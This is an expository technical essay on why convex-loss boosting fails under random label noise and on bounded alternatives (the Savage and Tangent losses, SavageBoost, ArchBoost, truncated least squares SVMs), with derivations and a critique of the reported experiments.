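The squared loss misclassifies the penalizers even on clean data, because it penalises the large-margin example for scoring above 1. Label noise doesn't cause this failure. For any ρ, the noisy loss (1 − ρ)(1 − s)² + ρ(1 + s)² equals (s − (1 − 2ρ))² plus a constant, so label flips only lower the target score from 1 to 1 − 2ρ. This shrinks both weights by the same factor and leaves every decision unchanged. In *The perils of being unhinged*, Long and Servedio (2021) found a similar weakness in the unhinged loss, 1 − v, which is robust to random flips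 but can still misclassify half of a clean, separable data set.

### How much noise it takes

The exponential loss is more fragile than the logistic loss, though the table makes them look about equally fragile. The penalizers are classified correctly only if w₁ exceeds w₂. With γ = 0.01 and the exponential loss, that requires w₁ to reach about 15. A flipped copy of the large-margin example then has a pull of e^15, more than 3 million, so even a tiny fraction of flipped labels keeps w₁ from getting there. The exponential loss fails on these data once the noise rate exceeds about 6 in a billion.

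The logistic loss has a pull of at most 1, so the flipped copies together can push w₁ down with a force of at most ρ. When the penalizers are at the boundary, the three examples with small features push w₁ up with a combined force of about 1.2γ. A model trained with the logistic loss therefore classifies everything correctly until ρ reaches about 1.2γ, which is 1.2 per cent here.

*A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) likewise attributes LogitBoost's greater robustness to its much smaller penalty on badly misclassified examples. Limiting the pull of such examples therefore helps a great deal when noise is light. But the theorem still applies, because for any fixed noise rate one can choose a smaller γ. Long and Servedio leave open whether boosters of this kind might tolerate noise at rates that depend on γ, and cite earlier work in which "smooth" boosting algorithms tolerate even malicious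 noise at such rates.

### Where the proof uses convexity

For a general loss, the slope σ(s) − 0.9 becomes

Z(s) = (1 − ρ)φ′(s) − ρφ′(−s).

At s = 0 this is (1 − 2ρ)φ′(0), which is negative, so every example initially pushes its score up. As s grows, the first term vanishes because the loss flattens out toward zero. The second term, −ρφ′(−s), stays at least ρ|φ′(0)| however large s becomes, because the pull of a convex loss never weakens as the margin falls. A large enough w₁ therefore always meets resistance from the flipped copies of (1, 0), while the push from the other three examples is proportional to γ.

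If γ is small, the resistance keeps w₁ moderate. The second equation, 5Z(q) = 2Z(p), then holds only if w₂ is of order 1/γ. In the formal proof, Long and Servedio set w₂ = (1 + γ)w₁, which puts the penalizers barely on the wrong side of the decision boundary, and use the continuity of φ′ to show that some value of γ satisfies both equations.

This proof fails at the second term for a redescending loss. The loss's pull on the flipped copies fades as w₁ grows, so the resistance can fade too. But this doesn't guarantee that training will find the right weights.

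### Early stopping and smaller weights

Practitioners often protect a booster from noise by stopping it early or limiting its weights. Stopping early would work on the data above. Boosting changes one weight at a time, starting with the one for which the loss has the steepest slope. In the first round, boosting with the logistic loss raises w₁ to 2.34, and the classifier gets all four examples right. w₂ jumps to about 18.8 only in the second round.

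Long and Servedio close this loophole by rotating the data. Each score depends only on the lengths of the weight vector and the example and the angle between them, so rotating all the examples about the origin rotates the best weight vector with them. They choose a rotation that puts the best weight vector along one of the two axes, and show that the loss also falls more steeply along that axis than along the other. The first round therefore reaches the global minimum, which misclassifies half of the clean data. Later rounds cannot lower the loss, so the theorem holds for any number of rounds.

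The counterexample for limited weights uses different data. The booster must keep |w₁| + |w₂| ≤ C, for a C chosen in advance. Slightly more than half of the examples sit at (2γ, −γ) and the rest at (−γ, 2γ), all with the label +1. Equal positive weights classify every example correctly. But if γ is tiny compared with 1/C, every margin the booster can reach is close to zero, where any smooth loss is nearly linear. With a linear loss, increasing the margin of a correctly classified example reduces the loss as much as increasing the margin of a misclassified one by the same amount. The booster therefore puts all its weight on w₁, which favours the larger group, and misclassifies the smaller group.

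That second construction is little evidence about the effect of noise, because the same calculation gives the same answer with ρ = 0. The limit C alone is enough to ruin the classifier on clean data. Long and Servedio acknowledge that their result doesn't rule out the possibility that a limit that adapts to the data would help, although they suspect it wouldn't.

### A version with yes/no features

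The three-point data set depends on base classifiers that return any number between −1 and 1, whereas many boosters use classifiers that answer only +1 or −1. Long and Servedio have no theorem for those, so they ran an experiment. Each of 100 data sets had 4,000 examples with 21 features, each equal to +1 or −1. The examples imitated the three roles:

- 1,000 large-margin examples, in which all 21 features agreed with the label;
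- 1,000 pullers, in which the first 11 features agreed with it and the last 10 did not;
- 2,000 penalizers, in which 5 of the first 11 features and 6 of the last 10 agreed with it.

A majority vote over all 21 features classifies every example correctly. A vote over only the first 11, which suits the large-margin examples and the pullers best, gets every penalizer wrong. Long and Servedio flipped each label with probability 0.1 and ran each booster for 100 rounds. The average training error was 33 per cent for AdaBoost, 30 per cent for LogitBoost and 27 per cent for MadaBoost. The majority vote's error would be about 10 per cent even if every flipped label counted as a mistake.

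The gentler losses did somewhat better, in the order one would expect from their pulls. None came close to the simple vote.

### The case against the linear model

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, accept the theorem but dispute the usual conclusion that convex losses are to blame. They attribute the failure to the model class, linear separators, and argue that a convex loss would have worked with a richer class.

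Their case rests on what symmetric noise does to class probabilities. Let η be the true probability that the label at some x is +1. After the flips, a label of +1 is either a genuine +1 that survived or a −1 that flipped, so its probability is

η̃ = (1 − ρ)η + ρ(1 − η) = (1 − 2ρ)η + ρ.

Subtracting ½ gives η̃ − ½ = (1 − 2ρ)(η − ½). Since ρ is below one half, the factor 1 − 2ρ is positive. The noise moves every probability towards one half but never past it. With ρ = 0.1, a true probability of 0.7 becomes 0.66, and a true probability of 1 becomes 0.9.

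Mansour and colleagues combine this with the theory of proper losses. A loss on probability forecasts is proper if its expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. The logistic loss is proper once σ converts the score into a probability, so its slope, σ(s) − η̃, is zero exactly where the forecast equals η̃. If the model can choose its forecast separately at each x, minimising a proper loss, convex or not, on noisy data therefore gives η̃ everywhere. Predicting the class with a probability above one half then gives the same decisions as clean data would.

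In the three-point data, every example has a true probability of 1, which becomes 0.9 with label noise. A flexible model would therefore give every example a score of 2.2, with an average loss of 0.325 and no errors. The linear model can't do this, because one example requires w₁ = 2.2 and the others, if w₂ = 0, require w₁ = 220.

Adding just a constant term b to the model would prevent the failure, since all the labels are +1 and the best solution is then b = 2.2 with both weights at zero. This no longer works if half of the examples are replaced with mirror images, so that (1, 0) with the label +1 also appears as (−1, 0) with the label −1, and so on. By symmetry the best constant is then zero and the failure returns. But adding a single base classifier that returns only the sign of x₁ still prevents it. With a weight of 2.2 on that classifier and none on the others, every example has its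 ideal score. The original model can't give scores of the same size to points near the boundary and points far from it.

Mansour and colleagues built ModaBoost, a general boosting algorithm that keeps the convex loss but isn't limited to linear separators. They use it and an extension of the negative result to trace the failure on Long and Servedio's problem to the linear model.

Long and Servedio touch on this idea in the original paper, where they explain why their result doesn't contradict earlier proofs that boosting reaches the best possible error rate with enough data. Those proofs require the weighted votes to do as well as any function at all, and if any function is allowed, they write, an algorithm can "make all errors equally cheap". They also point to boosters that provably tolerate random label flips at any rate below one half. Those algorithms sort the data into separate bins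 as they go and build a branching program, a relative of the decision tree, instead of a weighted vote. For noise rates below one quarter, such a booster gets the three-point data completely right.

### Which diagnosis is right

The first version of Mansour and colleagues' paper, *What killed the Convex Booster ?*, limited its verdict to Long and Servedio's specific context. The published version has a new title, and its abstract states more bluntly that "Losses or algorithms are neither to blame." That goes too far, because replacing the logistic loss with the 0-1 loss fixes the failure while keeping the linear model. A classifier with error rate e on the clean labels has error rate ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e on the noisy labels, which is lowest when e is lowest. Minimising the number of noisy errors over linear classifiers therefore finds a perfect one. In the example, its noisy error rate is 10 per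 cent, against 50 per cent for the logistic solution.

Changing either the loss or the model alone can repair the failure, so neither is solely responsible. In 2009, *Composite Binary Losses* remarked that existing results didn't make clear whether robustness depends on the loss, the algorithm or a combination of the two. On Long and Servedio's data, robustness depends on the combination of loss and model. The choice between the repairs is mostly practical, because the 0-1 loss is NP-hard to minimise in general and a richer model needs more data.

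Long and Servedio proved that no loss in their class has a guarantee that holds for every set of base classifiers and every separable data set. A convex loss may still do well on a particular problem, and with a rich enough model and enough data it will. The papers quoted in *What killed the Convex Booster ?* often overstate the result, and the words "defeats all" in Long and Servedio's title encourage this. *A more robust boosting algorithm* also reports that random label noise is a problem for "any boosting algorithm" with a convex potential function, and doesn't mention the base classifiers.

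The weak point of the rival diagnosis is its assumption of "enough data", because the formula for η̃ concerns true probabilities and a training algorithm has only samples. With ρ = 0.1 and five noisy labels at each location, a fully flexible model predicts the majority label, which is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. With a single label at each location, the model lowers its training loss by reproducing that label, and it gets 10 per cent of the locations wrong. Real data sets with many features are usually closer to the second case, since few inputs repeat exactly. A flexible model then needs some other restraint, such as smoothing over neighbouring inputs, and the argument from proper losses doesn't provide one.

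In Dietterich's experiments, AdaBoost combined up to 100 decision trees, which made it far more flexible than a linear model in two features, but it still performed badly at 20 per cent noise. A lack of flexibility therefore can't explain the failure. Flexibility alone doesn't explain it either, because bagging used the same kind of tree and performed well. The more likely cause is that the exponential loss moved half of the weight onto mislabelled examples, as Dietterich measured, and the trees were flexible enough to fit the wrong labels.

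The theorem applies most directly when the features are fixed, the score is linear in them, and a richer model isn't feasible. Long and Servedio mention applications with so many features that boosting decision trees is impractical. More data won't help there, because their result already assumes unlimited data, and switching from the exponential to the logistic loss only raises the noise rate at which the classifier fails.

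## The Savage loss: derivation, shape and the SavageBoost experiments

Long and Servedio's proof requires that an example's pull on the classifier never fade as the classifier gets that example more wrong, but under the Savage loss the pull does fade. Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos derived this loss in *On the Design of Loss Functions for Classification* (2008), using the statistician Leonard Savage's 1971 work on how to pay forecasters so that reporting honestly is their best strategy.

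### Paying a forecaster to be honest

Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of rain is 0.7 and announces a probability q. A simple scheme pays q if it rains and 1 − q if it doesn't. The expected payment is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest at q = 1, so the forecaster does best by announcing 1 instead of 0.7.

Suppose instead that the penalty is (1 − q)² if it rains and q² if it doesn't. The expected penalty is 0.30 at q = 1 and 0.25 at q = 0.5, and its minimum is 0.21, at q = 0.7. This penalty is a strictly proper loss because no other forecast does as well as the honest one.

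Savage worked out which schemes have this property. He wrote about rewards, but losses work the same way with the sign reversed. Let ℓ₊(q) be the penalty if the event happens and ℓ₋(q) the penalty if it doesn't. With true probability η, the expected loss is

L(η, q) = ηℓ₊(q) + (1 − η)ℓ₋(q).

Write C(η) for the expected loss of an honest forecast, L(η, η). For a fixed q, L is a straight line in η that meets the curve C at η = q. If the loss is proper, the line can't go below the curve anywhere, because an honest forecast would then be worse than q. The line is therefore the tangent to C at q:

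L(η, q) = C(q) + (η − q)C′(q).

A smooth curve that never rises above its tangents is concave. The argument also works backwards, so any smooth concave C gives a proper loss. Setting η to 1 and then to 0 gives the two penalties:

ℓ₊(q) = C(q) + (1 − q)C′(q)

ℓ₋(q) = C(q) − qC′(q)

A single concave curve C thus determines the whole loss. For the squared penalty, C(η) = η(1 − η), and forecasting q when the true probability is η raises the expected penalty by (η − q)². Savage also showed that the increase from forecasting q instead of η depends on η − q alone if and only if C is quadratic.

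### From the curve to the loss

People who design classifiers usually start by choosing φ, which determines the best score at each probability η and the expected loss C*(η) at that score.

| Loss | Best score | Minimum expected loss C*(η) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | 2η − 1 | 4η(1 − η) |
| Hinge | sign of 2η − 1 | 2 min(η, 1 − η) |
| Exponential | ½ log(η/(1 − η)) | 2√(η(1 − η)) |
| Logistic | log(η/(1 − η)) | −η log η − (1 − η) log(1 − η) |

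Reading the middle column backwards turns a score into a probability, a conversion called the link function. The hinge loss doesn't have one because its best score is +1 for every probability above one half.

Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos reversed the order. They chose the curve C* and the link separately and then calculated φ, which leaves room for many losses with the same C*. If the link gives the probability q to the score v, the loss is the penalty ℓ₊ from above:

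φ(v) = C*(q) + (1 − q)C*′(q).

The same φ must work for both labels, so C* and the link must treat the classes symmetrically. C* must have the same value at η and 1 − η, and the link must assign the probability 1 − q to the score −v. Then φ(−v) equals ℓ₋(q), as required.

They chose the curve C*(η) = η(1 − η), a quarter of the squared loss's curve, because they judged the squared loss's curve to be the closest of the smooth curves in the table to the lowest possible error rate, min(η, 1 − η). They chose the logistic link, with best score ½ log(η/(1 − η)), because LogitBoost had been less sensitive to outliers than other boosters in earlier experiments.

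Neither reason is strong. *Composite Binary Losses* notes that the squared loss and the 0-1 loss have similar C* curves but very different curvature, and the curvature determines which errors in the probability are penalized heavily. The 0-1 loss penalizes only errors that cross one half, while the squared loss gives equal weight to errors at all probabilities. The exponential loss also has exactly this link, so the link can't explain why LogitBoost is more robust than AdaBoost.

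The rest is algebra. Since C*′(q) = 1 − 2q,

φ = q(1 − q) + (1 − q)(1 − 2q) = (1 − q)(q + 1 − 2q) = (1 − q)².

The logistic link is q = 1/(1 + e^(−2v)), so 1 − q = 1/(1 + e^(2v)) and

φ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(2v))².

The Savage loss is the squared difference between 1 and the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. Forecasters call this the Brier score.

The ordinary squared loss is 4(1 − q)² with the link q = (1 + v)/2, which does not keep q between 0 and 1. At v = −7, the misfiled spam with 10 links gets a "probability" of −3 and a loss of 4 × 16 = 64. The Savage loss can't exceed 1, entirely because its logistic link keeps q between 0 and 1.

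*Composite Binary Losses* also shows that every proper loss is convex when paired with its "canonical" link, in which the score rises with the probability at the rate −C″. For C*(η) = η(1 − η), that rate is constant, so the canonical link is linear and the result is, up to scale, the ordinary squared loss, which is convex and unbounded. With the logistic link, the same C* gives a non-convex, bounded loss.

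### The shape of the Savage loss

The pull of the Savage loss is

|φ′(v)| = 4e^(2v)/(1 + e^(2v))³ = 4q(1 − q)².

The pull's derivative with respect to q is 4(1 − q)(1 − 3q), so the pull peaks at q = 1/3, where it equals 16/27 (about 0.59). This corresponds to a margin of v = −½ log 2 (about −0.35). The loss is convex above that margin and concave below it, where it flattens out towards 1.

Near v = 0 the loss is almost the same as a quarter of the squared loss. Since 1 − q = (1 − tanh v)/2, it can be written as

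φ(v) = (1 − tanh v)²/4,

and tanh v is close to v when v is small. At v = 0 the two functions have the same value, slope and curvature.

| Margin v | Savage loss | Savage pull | Squared loss ÷ 4 | Its pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.000006 | 0.00002 | 1 | 1 (towards lower scores) |
| 1 | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| −0.35 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| −1 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 1 | 1 |
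| −3 | 0.995 | 0.010 | 4 | 2 |
| −7 | 1.000 | 0.000003 | 16 | 4 |

The logistic link also removes the squared loss's penalty for being "too correct", since tanh v never exceeds 1.

In the spam example, suppose we fix w = 1 and train only b. The mislabelled message with 10 links moves the squared-loss boundary from 3 links to about 4.1. It moves the Savage boundary by about 0.00001 links.

The protection against outliers depends on the size of the scores. An example at v = −1 still has 62 per cent of the maximum pull. Doubling every score moves it to v = −2, where its pull falls from 0.37 to 0.07. While all the scores are close to zero, as they usually are at the start of training, an outlier has much the same effect under the Savage loss as under the squared loss. Once the scores are large, the examples that the classifier gets badly wrong have almost no pull, including unusual ones that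 are correctly labelled.

### What exactly is convex

Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos argue that the convexity of φ is unimportant, because the choice of C* "completely determines the convexity of the conditional risk", meaning the expected loss at a single x. For the Savage loss, this expected loss is

(q − η)² + η(1 − η),

which is indeed convex in the predicted probability q. If training could choose q separately at every x, it would face a simple bowl-shaped problem at each one.

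As a general claim, though, this is wrong. The concavity of C* guarantees that the extra expected loss from a wrong forecast is convex in the true probability η, but training varies q, while the data determine η. For example, when η = 1, the expected exponential loss is √((1 − q)/q), which is concave for q above 0.75, even though C* is concave and the loss is convex in the score.

A training algorithm adjusts scores through a model's parameters, so convexity in q also isn't what it needs. At a single x, the expected Savage loss falls as the score increases to its best value and then rises, but it flattens out on both sides, so it isn't convex in the score. *Composite Binary Losses* proves that every proper loss with a smooth, invertible link has this single-valley shape. But a sum of single-valley functions can have several valleys, so the average training loss can have local minima. The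 same paper shows that the average loss is convex in the scores on every data set only if φ is convex, a condition the Savage loss doesn't meet.

### SavageBoost and its weight rule

To test the loss, Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos built a booster called SavageBoost. It follows Real AdaBoost, a version of AdaBoost by Friedman and colleagues in which each weak classifier contributes a real-valued score instead of a plain vote. The printed algorithm has these steps:

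1. Give each of the n examples a weight of 1/n.
2. Fit a weak classifier to the weighted examples so that it estimates p(x), the probability that the label at x is +1. A decision tree can use the weighted share of +1 labels in each of its regions.
3. Add G(x) = ½ log(p(x)/(1 − p(x))) to the total score.
4. Multiply each example's weight by e^(yG(x)) and go back to step 2.

After the last round, the sign of the total score is the predicted class.

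Step 4 appears to have a sign error. Real AdaBoost multiplies each weight by e^(−yG(x)), which raises the weight of examples the weak classifier gets wrong. The printed rule has the opposite sign, so an example with margin v gets a weight proportional to e^v. The table compares this weight with the slope of the Savage loss, which is the weight that minimising the loss would imply.

| Margin v | Printed rule, e^v | Slope of the Savage loss | Real AdaBoost, e^(−v) |
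|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.0013 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| −0.35 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 1.4 |
| −2 | 0.14 | 0.069 | 7.4 |
| −7 | 0.0009 | 0.000003 | 1,097 |

The printed rule and the slope both give little weight to badly misclassified examples. But the printed rule gives the most weight to examples the classifier already gets right, while the slope gives those very little.

Suppose +1 labels have three times the weight of −1 labels in some region of a tree. Real AdaBoost reweights the region so that the two labels have equal weight, and the next weak classifier has to find something new. The printed rule raises the ratio from three to nine. If the next tree has the same region, it makes the same prediction there with twice the score.

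The rule also contradicts step 3. If the current score at x is f, the best increment brings the score to ½ log(η/(1 − η)). The formula for G gives this increment only if the weights of +1 and −1 examples at x are in the ratio e^(−2f). The slope of the Savage loss and the weights of Real AdaBoost both give this ratio, but the printed rule gives e^(2f).

Correcting the sign isn't enough to explain the experiments, because it would turn SavageBoost into Real AdaBoost, and the paper reports clearly different results for the two. The code may have used the slope as the weight, but the paper doesn't say so.

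### Results on ten data sets

The experiments used ten small data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection of benchmarks. Eight are medical. Four of these cover breast cancer (including one on survival after surgery), and the others cover diabetes, liver disorders, heart disease and echocardiograms. The two non-medical sets cover sonar signals and tic-tac-toe positions. Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos contaminated the data with different percentages of outliers, ran each booster for up to 50 rounds and measured its error by five-fold validation. The last column counts the data sets on which each algorithm had the lowest error.

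| Algorithm | 0% outliers | 5% outliers | 40% outliers | Wins at 0%, 5%, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SavageBoost | 19.22% | 19.91% | 25.9% | 4, 4, 6 |
| LogitBoost | 20.96% | 22.04% | 31.73% | 4, 4, 3 |
| Real AdaBoost | 23.99% | 25.34% | 33.18% | 2, 2, 0 |
| AdaBoost | 24.58% | 26.45% | 38.22% | 0, 0, 1 |

SavageBoost has the lowest average error at every outlier level, and its error also rises the least. As outliers increase from 0 to 40 per cent, its error rises by 6.7 points, compared with 9.2 for Real AdaBoost, 10.8 for LogitBoost and 13.6 for AdaBoost.

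Part of SavageBoost's lead over Real AdaBoost does not come from the added outliers. It is already 4.8 points ahead without them, about two thirds of its lead at 40 per cent contamination. The original data may already contain some wrong labels, but the algorithms may also differ in ways unrelated to outliers. Against LogitBoost, SavageBoost wins on the same number of data sets at 0 and 5 per cent, and is clearly ahead only at 40 per cent, a level few real data sets reach.

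The paper reports no standard errors, which matters with data sets this small. It doesn't name the weak classifiers, and it refers to an earlier paper on support vector machines for the contamination procedure. It also doesn't compare the Savage loss with any other bounded loss. These gaps, along with the uncertainty about the weight rule, make it hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the Savage loss.

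SavageBoost also needed only 25 rounds on average with no added outliers, compared with 45 for Real AdaBoost and 50 for LogitBoost. The paper attributes this to the bounded loss but doesn't test that explanation. LogitBoost's average equals the limit of 50, so it ran all 50 rounds on every data set and might have improved with more.

*Composite Binary Losses* also raises a theoretical doubt, concluding that the arguments for the robustness of non-convex losses "need further investigation." Some non-convex losses, including the Savage loss, are strictly proper, so random label flips shift their best forecasts just as they do for the logistic loss. Under such flips, the Savage loss can therefore have an advantage over the logistic loss only when the data or the model's flexibility is limited, as is the case in practice.

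### The Tangent loss

Masnadi-Shirazi, Mahadevan and Vasconcelos (2010), in *On the Design of Robust Classifiers for Computer Vision*, argue that a robust loss should penalise large positive margins as well as large negative ones. They derived the Tangent loss with the same method. It uses the squared loss's curve, C*(η) = 4η(1 − η), with the link q = arctan(v) + ½, which gives

φ(v) = 4(1 − q)² = (2 arctan v − 1)².

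This loss is 1 at v = 0 and falls to zero at v ≈ 0.55. It rises on both sides of that point, approaching about 4.6 for very confident correct predictions and about 17.2 for very confident wrong ones. A correct prediction with a margin of 7 has a loss of 3.5, the same as a wrong prediction with a margin of about −0.46. The values of q can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so they aren't always usable as probabilities.

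Like the squared loss, the Tangent loss penalises large positive margins, the flaw that Friedman and colleagues blamed for the squared loss's weaker results in boosting. But the Tangent loss is bounded, and its pull fades as the margin grows in either direction. The correctly labelled spam message that a logging fault recorded with 30 links has a margin of 27 under the score x − 3. Its pull is 52 under the squared loss and about 0.01 under the Tangent loss. Under the Savage loss it is practically zero, so this example doesn't show why a robust loss would need the extra penalty.

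Masnadi-Shirazi and colleagues report that their boosting algorithm, TangentBoost, consistently outperformed earlier ones in scene classification, object tracking and multiple instance learning, where labels apply to groups of examples. *Variable margin losses for classifier design* uses the same design method for a purpose other than handling outliers, building families of losses in which one parameter controls the margin. Choosing that parameter by cross-validation gave the best results.

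### ArchBoost

*Boosting in the Presence of Outliers* (Li and Bradic, 2018) introduced ArchBoost, a boosting algorithm that explicitly weights each example by the magnitude of the loss's slope at the example's current margin. Each round fits a weak classifier to the weighted data, converts its probability estimates into a score h(x), finds the multiple α of h that lowers the training loss most, and adds αh to the total score.

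The weight rule and the search for α fit together. At the best α, the derivative of the training loss is zero, so

Σ φ′(vᵢ)·yᵢ·h(xᵢ) = 0,

where vᵢ is the new margin of example i. With the pulls as weights, the weak classifier just added has no remaining correlation with the labels. The next one has to find something new, as in AdaBoost, but badly misclassified examples no longer dominate the search.

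Li and Bradic use a family of losses with a parameter γ > 1:

φ(v) = 2^γ/(1 + e^v)^γ.

With γ = 2, this is the Savage loss except for the scales of the score and the loss. Li and Bradic (2015), in *Boosting in the presence of outliers*, the preprint of the same paper, note the equivalence and add that the scale of the score does not affect their algorithm. The pull peaks at v = −log γ, so with a smaller γ it starts to weaken on examples that are less badly misclassified. They exclude γ = 1, which gives the sigmoid loss. The best score for that loss is infinite wherever one class is more likely than the other, so it doesn't show how much more likely that class is. They recommend a γ of 1.5 or 2.

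#### What the theory covers

Li and Bradic prove that each round lowers the training loss until no weak classifier can improve it, so the loss converges. To prove that it converges to the lowest possible value, they assume further conditions, including step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate and a good solution that stays close enough to the current score. Under more conditions, and if the number of rounds grows more slowly than the number of examples, the error rate approaches the lowest possible for the distribution that produced the data.

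They also derive a bound on the influence function. An outlier's influence is at most a constant plus a term proportional to its pull. As the outlier's margin becomes more negative, the bound grows without limit for the exponential loss, levels off for the logistic loss, and falls back to the constant for the γ family. This supports the idea that a fading pull protects the classifier, but it is only an upper bound. It applies to a smooth kernel classifier with a penalty on its size, not to boosted trees, and it assumes that the fitted classifier is already close to the ideal one and that no label is certain at any x.

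Their other robustness result gives a condition under which a boosting round that uses contaminated data still lowers the loss on the clean examples. The outliers must not hold too much of the weight in any region of the tree. If the weighted labels in a region split 80 to 20, for example, the outliers can hold up to 60 per cent of the weight. The choice of loss affects how easily they exceed such a limit. If an example's label has a probability of only 0.001, Real AdaBoost gives it about 32 times the weight of an example on the boundary, while ArchBoost with γ = 2 gives it 0.008 times the weight of a boundary example.

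#### What the experiments found

The clearest gains came on Long and Servedio's data with 21 yes/no features. Li and Bradic trained on 800 examples with 10 per cent of the labels flipped, and measured errors against the correct labels. Real AdaBoost misclassified 25.07 per cent and LogitBoost 22.59 per cent, while ArchBoost with γ = 2 misclassified 0.02 per cent and RobustBoost 0.21 per cent. RobustBoost is the algorithm from *A more robust boosting algorithm*, and its loss changes from round to round.

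The three-point version of the problem shows why a gradient that shrinks for badly misclassified examples can help. Under the logistic loss, flipped copies of the large-margin example kept w₁ too small. Under the Savage loss with the same 10 per cent noise, the perfect classifier with w₁ = 110 and w₂ = 0 has an average noisy loss of only 0.0925, because each flipped copy has a loss of at most 1. Solutions with w₁ near 1.1, the best value for the large-margin example, have an average noisy loss of at least 0.19.

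ArchBoost can also help to find corrupted examples. Li and Bradic simulated 2,000 examples, added heavy-tailed noise to the features of some, and ran 800 rounds of boosting. With up to about 10 per cent of the examples corrupted, at least 99 per cent of those that ArchBoost misclassified more than 600 times were corrupted, compared with 30 to 38 per cent for AdaBoost. These percentages don't show how many corrupted examples each method missed.

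On real data the gains were smaller. The next table gives average test errors on two data sets, one on breast cancer and one on faults in electric motors. It includes gradient boosting with the bounded loss that ArchBoost uses at γ = 1.5. Gradient boosting fits each weak classifier by least squares to the slopes of the loss.

| Algorithm | Cancer, 0% flipped | Cancer, 15% flipped | Motors, 0% flipped | Motors, 15% flipped |
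|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArchBoost, γ = 2 | 3.47% | 6.67% | 5.79% | 14.34% |
| ArchBoost, γ = 1.5 | 3.43% | 5.92% | 5.21% | 12.85% |
| Gradient boosting, γ = 1.5 | 5.44% | 8.11% | 12.52% | 19.31% |
| RobustBoost | 4.71% | 6.53% | 6.82% | 12.81% |
| LogitBoost | 4.82% | 6.83% | 6.18% | 14.97% |
| AdaBoost | 4.06% | 7.07% | 6.77% | 17.34% |

With 15 per cent of the labels flipped, ArchBoost with γ = 1.5 beats LogitBoost by 0.9 points on the cancer data and 2.1 points on the motor data. Results of single runs on the cancer data vary by about 2 points.

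The difference between ArchBoost and gradient boosting is larger, even though both use the same bounded loss. Gradient boosting does worse than LogitBoost in all four columns, and its error on the clean motor data is more than twice that of ArchBoost. In the preprint, Li and Bradic also tried gradient boosting with an exponential loss cut off at v = −2, and found only a very small improvement over AdaBoost. A bounded loss therefore doesn't make a booster robust by itself, and a poor training procedure can cancel its benefits.

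Neither version of the paper tests ArchBoost against SavageBoost, a comparison that would settle the questions about SavageBoost. With γ = 2, the two algorithms minimise the same loss and differ only in how they weight the examples and choose each step.

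## Truncated least squares: squared error with a ceiling

ArchBoost and gradient boosting got quite different results from the same bounded loss, so how we minimise such a loss matters as well as its shape. We can see why with truncated least squares, because each training step is an ordinary least-squares fit that we can follow by hand. The loss is squared error up to a threshold τ and constant beyond it.

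### The least-squares support vector machine

A support vector machine fits the training examples while keeping its parameters small, usually with the hinge loss. The least-squares version, which Suykens and Vandewalle introduced in 1999, replaces the hinge loss with squared error. It minimises

(λ/2)‖w‖² + (1/n) Σ ½ξᵢ², where ξᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ) is the error on example i

and λ sets the strength of the penalty on w. To follow curved boundaries, the score is linear in a long list of features computed from x. Training never needs the list itself, only a kernel k(x, z), which measures how similar two inputs are.

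The method is attractive because setting the derivatives to zero gives one system of linear equations:

aᵢ + (1/nλ) Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)aⱼ + b = yᵢ for every i, and Σ aᵢ = 0.

Solving it gives the classifier f(x) = (1/nλ) Σⱼ aⱼk(xⱼ, x) + b. Training an ordinary support vector machine requires solving a quadratic programme, a constrained problem that takes many iterations.

The same equations show why the method is fragile. In the first one, everything on the left except aᵢ adds up to f(xᵢ), so aᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ). Each example's coefficient in the classifier is its error, so the examples that fit worst get the largest coefficients, whereas the hinge loss puts a fixed limit on every coefficient. Few errors are exactly zero, so nearly all the training examples stay in the formula, which makes the classifier slow on large data sets.

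### The concave-convex procedure

The truncated least squares loss is

L(ξ) = ½ min(ξ², τ²).

Its pull is |ξ| up to the threshold and zero beyond it, so it is a redescending loss whose pull vanishes in a single jump. The loss isn't convex, but it is the difference of two functions that are:

L(ξ) = ½ξ² − D(ξ), where D(ξ) = 0 if |ξ| ≤ τ, and ½(ξ² − τ²) otherwise.

The concave-convex procedure uses this split to turn the problem into a series of least-squares problems. It starts from the plain least-squares fit and replaces D, for each example, with its tangent line at the current error. The slope of that line, γᵢ, is ξᵢ if the error is beyond the threshold and zero if it isn't. Apart from a constant, the loss on the i-th example becomes ½ξ² − γᵢξ, or equivalently ½(ξ − γᵢ)². This is squared error with the label yᵢ changed to yᵢ − γᵢ. The procedure solves the resulting linear system, computes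 the new errors, and repeats until nothing changes.

For an example beyond the threshold, yᵢ − γᵢ equals yᵢ − ξᵢ, which is the current prediction f(xᵢ). So the procedure replaces the labels of suspected outliers with the classifier's current predictions. Once the fit has converged, the coefficient of such an example is exactly zero.

A round never increases the total loss. The tangent to D lies on or below D, so subtracting the tangent instead of D gives a curve that lies on or above L and touches it at the current error. Lowering this upper curve therefore lowers L at least as much. But the procedure can stop at any stationary point, and finding the global minimum is NP-hard in general.

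Only the right-hand side of the linear system changes between rounds, so one can invert the matrix once and reuse it. Each round after the first then takes only on the order of n² operations, as Zhou and Zhou (2020) point out in *Unified SVM Algorithm Based on LS-DC Loss*.

### The same loss as a choice of weights

Chen and Zhou (2018), in *Sparse algorithm for robust LSSVM in primal space*, rewrite the truncated loss as a minimum over a weight ω ≥ 0:

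½ min(ξ², τ²) = min over ω of [½ωξ² + ½τ² max(0, 1 − ω)].

For ω between 0 and 1, the bracket equals ½τ² + ½ω(ξ² − τ²), a straight line in ω. If |ξ| is below τ, the line slopes down and the best weight is 1. If |ξ| is above τ, the line slopes up and the best weight is 0. (Weights above 1 only add to the cost.)

This suggests a second way to train, which alternates between fitting least squares to the examples with weight 1 and updating the weights from the new errors. It avoids the need to choose weights in advance, which was the difficulty with an earlier remedy, the weighted least-squares support vector machine. That method gives smaller weights to examples that look unreliable after a first fit.

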